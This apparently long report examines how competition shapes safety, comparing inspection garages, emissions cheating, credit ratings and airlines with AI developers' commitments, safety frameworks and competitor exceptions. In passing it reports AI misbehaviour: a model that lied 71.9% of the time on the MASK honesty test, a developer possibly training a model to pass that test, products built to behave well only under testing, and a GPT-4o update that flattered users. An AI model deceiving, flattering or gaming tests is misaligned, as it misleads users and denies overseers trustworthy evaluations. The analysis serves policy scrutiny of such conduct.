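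Competition can also save lives by making a safer product cheaper. Lower air fares led some travellers to fly instead of driving, and driving is much more dangerous. Rose thought one estimate of this shift was implausibly large, but even a shift one-fifth that size would have saved more than 300 lives a year, which is more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the preceding ten years.

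### Races to the bottom in pollution and labour standards

The New York garages stopped short of a full race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards because its rivals have, until hardly any standard remains. On the straight-line estimate, a garage with six nearby rivals passed only about half a percentage point more cars than one with none, and would still have failed well over 5% of cars. The effect of extra rivals also appeared to level off at around the sixth.

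Carmakers have cheated on pollution standards too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that modelled cheating using cars' actual emissions, because Volkswagen had made laboratory results unreliable by installing devices that could detect a test and change how the car ran. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar cars buyers could choose instead. In their modelling, fiercer competition led to more cheating. Volkswagen's buyers probably didn't know about the devices, so firms may cheat under competition even when no customer asks them to.

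Bennett and colleagues suggest that pressure on suppliers to cut prices could lead them to neglect workplace safety, employ children or pay less than the legal minimum where enforcement is weak, but their data on garages can't confirm this. Labour standards also depend on governments, which may relax a law to keep factories from leaving, and a study of firms under one state's rules would miss that.

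When all competitors bend a rule, the outcome sometimes changes little. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Snyder, a co-author, on US liver-transplant centres that admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Competing centres did the same, so patients ended up in much the same order as if every centre had been honest. Rules that rank competitors against one another can still work despite this kind of cheating, unlike rules that limit pollution.

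### What kept standards up

In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every garage. These audits and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, but leniency still rose with competition. Allowing one fewer unset indicator seems to have done more to reduce leniency, because it made cheating harder for every garage, whether or not an inspector was present.

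The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate airline safety after economic deregulation. Crashes are also hard to conceal, and Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to penalise an unsafe airline. She suggests that falling profits may affect safety less at the largest airlines because the public knows more about them, regulators watch them more closely and they can raise money more easily. Since these factors were all present at the same time, it's difficult to say how much each contributed.

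### Which comparisons carry over to AI

Four features help explain why competition did more harm in some of these industries than in others. AI has more than one row in the table because its customers notice some faults quickly and may never notice others.

| Case | Can the paying customer see the defect? | Does the customer want the rule bent? | Who bears the harm? | How soon does it appear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
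| Emissions tests | Often | Yes | The public | Slowly, and hard to trace |
| Credit ratings | Sometimes | Yes | Investors | After years |
| Airline safety | Rarely before an accident | No | Passengers, crew and the airline | At once, but rarely |
| AI that makes errors in ordinary work | Often | No | Mainly the customer | Within days or weeks |
| AI with limits on military or other dangerous uses | Yes | Some do | Often outsiders | It varies |
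| AI that could cause a catastrophe | No | Few do, but many want the model sooner | The public, including the customer | Perhaps only once |

Competition should do the least damage to ordinary reliability. A business that buys an AI model to write software will notice when the software fails and can switch to a rival, much as investors can stop listening to a poor analyst. Competition should do more damage where faults are hidden, because customers can't reward a developer for avoiding faults they can't see.

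The comparison with garages applies well when a customer wants a developer to lift a restriction. After Anthropic refused, the Defense Department could turn to OpenAI, just as a driver whose car failed at one garage could take it to another. The size of the effect found among garages doesn't apply to AI developers, though, because garages compete for thousands of small customers, while a frontier developer may depend on a few very large ones.

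Aviation is the most reassuring case, but it's a poor comparison for catastrophic risk from AI. Rose's sample had about three accidents per million flights in the early 1980s, enough for regulators and insurers to learn which airlines were dangerous. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and no long-established safety regulator with the reach of the Federal Aviation Administration. A developer with a bad safety record may also be harder to identify than an airline that has crashed. The comparison works better for smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

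Garages and rating agencies are both hired inspectors, so those studies apply even more directly to outside evaluators of AI than to developers. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, adding more evaluators could weaken testing, because a strict one would be easier to replace. Having a regulator or the users pay should reduce that risk, as should fixed test procedures that leave less to the evaluator's judgement. A developer could still build a product that behaves well only under test, as Volkswagen did.

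Like AI developers, and unlike the garages and airlines, the rating agencies applied standards of their own. The garages broke state rules, but the agencies could become more generous without breaking any law or renaming their grades. A developer can likewise keep the name of a danger level in its safety framework while requiring less evidence that a model is below it.

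## Audits of how far AI developers keep their commitments

A broken safety promise at an AI developer may never come to light the way overly generous credit ratings did, when the rated companies defaulted. Outsiders who check such promises mostly compare them with what the developers publish about themselves.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

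In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies using only what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

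One indicator comes from a promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company earned the point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, earned it. Google did so because it had built trust and safety assessments into its preparations for launching a model. OpenAI did not earn the point but still had the highest total score.

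| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The journal's abstract gives the average as 52%. The paper itself also gives 53.3% and 54%, but the scores it lists average about 52.5%.

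The companies scored highest, with an average of 92%, on marking sound and images as AI-generated. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. They scored lowest, with an average of 17%, on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

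A company that guards its models well may still get a low score, because it has a good reason not to describe how it does so. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewards, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it.

### What a point is worth

The researchers in this study awarded points only for public evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they keep them.

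Some points were also very easy to earn. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, but they generally still received all four points on the indicators for marking such content, which made up 13 percentage points of their total. Without those four indicators, the average for all 16 companies would fall to about 46%.

Vague promises are also easy to keep. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the White House had never said what would be enough to keep a promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

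An earlier check had the same problem. In July 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, often in a weak form. For instance, they had promised rewards for reporting flaws, and he thought a scheme arguably complied even if it excluded many problems with the models. Wang and colleagues were stricter in at least one case, giving Salesforce no point for its reward scheme because the company didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

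### Late and missing safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This promise is easier to check. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework would state which levels of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

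METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled in the months after the deadline, lists ten of the 16 companies. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not published a policy. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had made the promise, and 12 companies in all had published a policy.

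Counting documents overstates compliance. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that most of the 16 developers had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both are on METR's list. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the group's monitoring, xAI had published only a draft made up largely of placeholders. The company released a more complete version in August 2025, six months late.

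In June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published the frameworks they had promised, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they had never promised one. An audit that counts only broken promises would therefore rate Alibaba above Z.ai, although neither has told the public when it would hold back a dangerous model.

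Even a company that published on time sets its own limits. If it later decides that a risk is tolerable, it can release the model without clearly breaking the Seoul promise.

### Models released without a matching safety report

Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the standard Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about this, Google said that its evaluations of the older model applied. It later said that it had also run more tests, and that these confirmed the release was safe.

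A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The higher score doesn't prove it, because a model can also improve on such a test by working longer on each problem. But the condition in Google's framework depends on performance, regardless of what caused it. If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update without giving outsiders a way to check.

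The clearest conflict with a written limit is xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released the model, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model carries out tasks on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or xAI may have trained this one to pass the test.

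OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, but the report led to an argument about what the company's framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and critics said it therefore also needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

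A company can also use a model widely in-house before safety testing is complete. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. A safety report published on release day would not show this delay unless the company chose to mention it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company developing it.

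### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades, with an A worth 4 points, a C worth 2 and a D worth 1.

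The next table adds the December 2025 grades and the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
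| Z.ai | 0.62 | D | 0.88 (D−) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | 0.87 (D−) | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | 0.65 (F) | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | No |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score in July 2026 was only 0.02 short of another C+. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, and its conduct seems unlikely to have improved and worsened that quickly.

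xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, because it lost almost half of its July 2025 score. Reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children. It had also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time.

In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (December 2025), the Future of Life Institute described a widening gap between the top three companies and the rest. The scores give this some support. From July 2025 to July 2026, the average of the top three rose from 2.17 to 2.32, while the average of the four other companies in both editions stayed at about 0.8. The leaders still did badly at preparing for the most extreme risks. No company scored above a D in that area in December 2025, according to The Independent, and the best grade in July 2026 was a D+.

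### A retreat that the grades hide

The institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model came close to certain danger levels. Some of the new wording makes a pause depend on what competitors do. The same four companies had also reversed bans on military use of their models.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary goes further than the reviewer did by applying the phrase to all four companies. The main finding doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

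The overall grades hardly reflect the retreat. All four companies scored higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, and they received the four best grades for their safety frameworks. The experts judged the quality of each company's current practice, so a company could weaken an important promise and still come first because its framework remained the most detailed. Companies without a framework could still gain a little credit for having signed a safety commitment.

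### How the companies replied, and how fair the grades are

Mistral, which came last, said the index penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. Its criticism is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is much harder once anyone can download it. But a developer of open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

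Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey despite repeated requests, according to Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reports how three companies responded after the December edition. OpenAI said it rigorously tested its models and shared its safety research, and Google DeepMind said its safety work would keep pace with its models' capabilities. xAI wrote "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated reply.

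Axios noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed the call, and it still got a D−, so this indicator probably had little effect on the grades.

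Disclosure is probably a bigger source of bias. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a company that does good work and doesn't disclose it will score badly. The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it's true.

Chinese companies may be at a particular disadvantage because they operate under binding national rules and make fewer voluntary promises than American companies. To reduce this problem, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules.

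### Size, age and market position

Neither company size nor age explains the scores well. Apple, one of the world's largest companies, came last in the White House study, while the much smaller Anthropic came second. Anthropic scored 80% and Inflection 37%, though both were young companies when they signed the commitments.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association set up by leading developers, is a much better guide to a company's score. Its six members took the top six places in the White House study and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The other early signer, Inflection, scored no better than most of the companies that signed later, so signing early may matter less than being a leading developer, though one company is weak evidence for this.

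In both audits, the companies competing hardest to build the best models tend to score highest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that competition weakens safety. The White House commitments fit leading developers best, and some of the other signatories hardly developed models. Leading developers also attract more attention from journalists and governments, and can afford more staff to write safety documents.

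A single snapshot can't separate the effect of competition from other influences, and the AI audits, unlike Becker and Milbourn's study of rating agencies, don't measure how much competitive pressure each company was under. Mistral's leaders, for example, have consistently played down the risks of frontier AI, so the company might have published no framework even without rivals.

The companies' explanations don't show whether competition was the cause either. In the replies that Gallagher reports, Google, xAI and OpenAI all argued about what their rules covered, and none blamed a competitor. But a company that skipped a step to keep up with competitors would have reason not to say so, because it would be admitting that it had broken its own rule. The rewritten pause pledges are better evidence, since some mention competitors directly.

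### The least careful developer

The nine scores in the July 2026 index average 1.27, which is a D. If only Anthropic's score improved, from 2.66 to 4.0, the average would rise to 1.42, a D+. In Polborn's earlier model, where the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone, that improvement would not make anyone safer.

Judging the industry by its best policy is a mistake. Anthropic's framework earned a B−, the highest grade in that area, while four of the nine companies had no framework. A government that studied only Anthropic's document would learn almost nothing about how those four decide whether a model is safe to release.

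A careless developer with a weak model can do less harm than a fairly careful one with a much stronger model. The index doesn't adjust for this, so the developer with the lowest score isn't always the most dangerous. By mid-2026, DeepSeek and Mistral were probably less worrying than their grades suggest, as long as their models lagged well behind the best.

That margin may not last long. All four companies without a framework publish open-weight models, and Epoch AI estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a model with an ability that Anthropic or OpenAI releases only with safeguards could soon be free to download from a company that has never said what it would refuse to release.

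## How developers rewrote their safety rules with rivals in view

After successive revisions to their safety promises, OpenAI and Anthropic can now each cite a rival's conduct as a reason to do less than their own rules would otherwise require.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

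Under this promise, a rival's progress would have made OpenAI more restrained. The idea resembles Ord's suggestion that competitors could agree on which of them drops out. In the Armstrong model, a team loses least by dropping out when enmity is low, and OpenAI suggested its enmity was low by saying it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped someone else build safe AGI. But it also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, which was a reason to keep racing. Because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, no rival could count on getting it.

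OpenAI later presented the promise as a check on its own incentives. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise alongside a cap on shareholders' returns meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, left out the charter's promise to help a rival that got close to AGI first, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI kept the charter on its website, so it isn't clear whether the company still considered itself bound. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. The promise has less point if many companies will have AGI. But OpenAI originally worried that developers would rush, and having more companies close to AGI doesn't make any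 of them rush less.

### The exception in the Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what they should be.

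The competitor exception is in a short section on "marginal risk", the danger that one more model adds to the existing danger. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this before it lowers the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

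These are real limits, and a rival's release can change only the safeguards for a dangerous model. It can't make the model count as an ordinary one, because OpenAI measures what a model adds to the tools available in 2021, before frontier AI.

Other parts of the exception are looser. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise, and the section doesn't require it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Outsiders would also find it hard to measure a reduction in safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the new version, found that the new framework connected tests to safeguards more clearly than its predecessor, but criticized it for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

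 In that critic's view, the new framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and must consider, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other companies use. The three conditions don't apply here, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a launch without OpenAI announcing that it had used its exception.

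OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception openly. The most likely occasion was Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra's own safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it did not cite a rival's model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards.

The wording may change. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might already have reached that level, and eleven days later it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way. OpenAI's announcement gave neither a date nor new wording, so it is unclear whether the exception will survive.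 On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the two-part test for Critical cyber ability from the 2025 version.

### Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

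The duty to pause was never as firm as it sounded. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outpaces safety. Well before the rewrite, a critic argued in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause until its safeguards were sufficient. Even so, the old wording gave employees and outsiders a promise they could hold the company to.

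Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the conditions reported in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, what Anthropic does about a dangerous model depends on its competitors:

| Anthropic's position | What it undertakes |
| --- | --- |
| It has a significant lead | To consider delaying, for as long as the lead lasts |
| It has strong evidence that every developer of highly capable models uses robust protections | To consider delaying |
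| Competitors are going ahead with weaker protections | It "will not necessarily delay" |

The situations in the first two rows were unusual in late 2026, because leads were short and several developers had no safety framework. Whether the policy ever requires a delay therefore depends on how Anthropic defines a "significant" lead and which companies it considers highly capable.

The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety. It then sets out Anthropic's own commitments, which include a Frontier Safety Roadmap describing its planned safety work and Risk Reports with provisions for outside review. Its commitments about competitors are in a separate appendix. This makes it clearer which protections depend on others, but it also moves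 some protections from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in the first 29 months and five between February and July 2026. The July version still included the appendix on competitors. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for the April and May amendments.

### The clauses side by side

| Developer and document | Clause | Trigger | Safeguard affected |
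| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, charter (2018) | Promise to stop competing | A safety-minded project is close to building AGI first | OpenAI stops racing and helps |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Marginal risk | OpenAI confirms that another developer has a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards for that kind of ability |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Baseline risk | Other companies' deployments already create danger | What OpenAI accepts as sufficient |
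| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Commitments related to competitors | Anthropic lacks a significant lead and competitors use weaker protections | Anthropic need not delay |

OpenAI's 2025 framework still includes a halt at the Critical level, so Tech Newsday went slightly too far when it concluded that no major developer still had a binding public commitment to halt if safety fell behind. But OpenAI can end the halt by specifying its own standards, and it is unclear from the framework whether the competitor exception could end it sooner.

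Google DeepMind and Meta both weakened their pause pledges, but that alone doesn't show that either company made its pledge depend on what rivals do.

### Arguments for an exception

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and take the lead. According to PC Gamer, co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

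The argument is stronger in a race that ends with the first deployment, as in Tan's model, than when each dangerous AI system adds its own risk. The purpose of the pause also matters. A company that stops for two months to fix its security may lose some customers, but it can return with much the same staff and computing power. It would lose far more influence if it gave up frontier development altogether.

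A second argument is that a conditional promise is more honest than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure. Regulators and customers can plan around a rule if they know when it will give way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such policies can be useful without being ironclad. Its writer had hoped that governments with enough political will would use companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation, and that where that will was lacking, those practices might be the best available.

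The weaker rule's honesty is an advantage, but it doesn't make the rule safer. If governments treat common practice as the minimum standard, a company that weakens its practice may lower that standard for everyone. GovAI notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A third defence comes from the theory of continuing rivalry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of retaliation helps to sustain restraint, and a company that promised to hold back whatever happened would give up that threat. By preserving the threat, an exception could help to keep both companies careful. This works only if the exception responds to what a rival has done and the rival cares about the response. OpenAI's clause fits the first requirement fairly well because it depends on a confirmed act. Anthropic's fits less well because the company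 can lose its lead even if no rival has been careless.

### When three developers hold matching exceptions

Critics mainly object that if every company has such a clause, the least careful company sets the standard. Suppose developers A, B and C each promise safeguards at level 10 on an invented scale of whole numbers. All three have OpenAI's exception, so each can go below 10 if a rival does, but must stay above that rival. The table shows the lowest levels the clause would allow.

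| Situation | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All keep their promises | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C releases a dangerous model at level 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C is at 10, but A wrongly concludes that it is at 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, one careless release lets two careful companies halve their safeguards without breaking a rule. They must stop there because neither may go as low as C. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival therefore prevents a complete race to the bottom, but how far the two can fall depends on how weak C's safeguards are.

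In the third row, A wrongly believes that C's safeguards are at level 4, so it lowers its own to 5 and announces this, as the clause requires. B and C now have the proof they need to drop to 6, and all three end up well below 10. The announcement could also prevent this if C quickly showed that its safeguards were better than A believed, but C would have to reveal details it may prefer to keep secret.

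The condition about overall risk might not stop developers from lowering their safeguards one after another either. Suppose C's release raises the chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5% a year, and A and B would each add 0.4 percentage points by lowering their safeguards. Each could argue that 0.4 points is not a meaningful increase on 5%. Together they would add 0.8 points, almost as much as the original risk. If C then repaired its model but A and B did not restore their safeguards, the risk would fall only to 1.8%.

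Anthropic's conditions create a different problem, because they can let developers launch dangerous models with unfinished safeguards even if no rival has yet done anything careless. Suppose that A, B and C each have such a model ready and need three more months to finish its safeguards. None has a significant lead or strong evidence about the others' protections, so neither condition for a delay applies and each can launch immediately. An unconditional duty to pause would make all three wait, while OpenAI's exception would make them wait until one of them could confirm that another had gone ahead.

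Reliable information about rivals would make Anthropic's rule stricter in this case. If evaluators confirmed that all three companies were holding back until their safeguards were ready, each would have a reason to wait. Common standards could have a similar effect. In late November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, partly so that careful companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

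### Whether good rules spread too

Companies also copy one another's safeguards. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, which leads others to adopt them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic.

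OpenAI's 2025 framework provides some independent evidence that developers copy each other's safety practices. In it, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. Copying improves safety only if the copied practice is a good one, and developers can copy a competitor exception as easily as a reporting requirement.

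The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. It works best for a company in the lead, and taking the lead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others both to race towards superintelligence and to improve their safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate.

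### What the wording proves about motive

The wording of a competitor exception is direct evidence that competition has entered the rules. Anthropic's duty to delay, for example, now depends partly on its lead over its rivals. It is harder to explain why the company adopted that wording.

In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The company's own admission that market pressure influenced a safety rule is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion. But blaming rivals also makes a retreat look less like a choice, and Anthropic did not say in the statement how much each cause mattered. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and those aims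 could also be sincere.

Pressure from the US defence secretary probably explains little of the rewrite. Tech Newsday reported that the rewrite coincided with a meeting at which he told Amodei to roll back limits on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. But Anthropic refused to drop those limits, and the duty to pause concerned a different kind of risk.

A more plausible complication is that the old promise had become harder to keep. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, but its models were much further from the dangerous levels, so it was unlikely to have to pause soon. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2025 that its own models' limitations had until then been enough to make them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. A company may drop a promise like this when it will soon have to act on it. Competition would still be part of the explanation, because much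 of what a company loses by pausing is business that goes to rivals.

Some changes have no visible connection with competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Whether or not that reason is convincing, counting every loosened rule as a result of competition would exaggerate competition's effect.

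Later versions of Anthropic's safety rules could better test whether rivals are the main reason it gave up an unconditional duty to pause. If they are, Anthropic should be willing to restore one when its competitors accept the same duty and outsiders can check that they keep it. If it still refused, competition would look more like an excuse.

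## Decisions to launch, delay or pause under commercial pressure

A company can follow its safety framework fully and still rush a launch, because frameworks seldom specify how long testing must last. It can also delay a model when no rule requires it to. Launches and delays therefore reveal pressure that comparing documents would miss. They are also harder to interpret, because a company that rushed a launch while it had rivals may have done so for other reasons.

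### Less time for testing at OpenAI

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine new models from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

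People who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for OpenAI's shorter model tests. OpenAI risked losing its technical lead over Google, Meta and xAI. It replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The shorter tests probably broke no promise, because OpenAI had told the White House in 2023 that it would test its models for dangerous abilities, but not for how long.

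Automation could explain some of the change, since tests that once took people weeks can now run overnight on a computer. But it mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

METR also said that it tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release, so the claim that testing became shorter doesn't depend only on unnamed people. But only unnamed people have explained why it became shorter, and testers who are given a deadline may not know the company's reason for it.

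### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Two weeks after that report, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Part of the cause was in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

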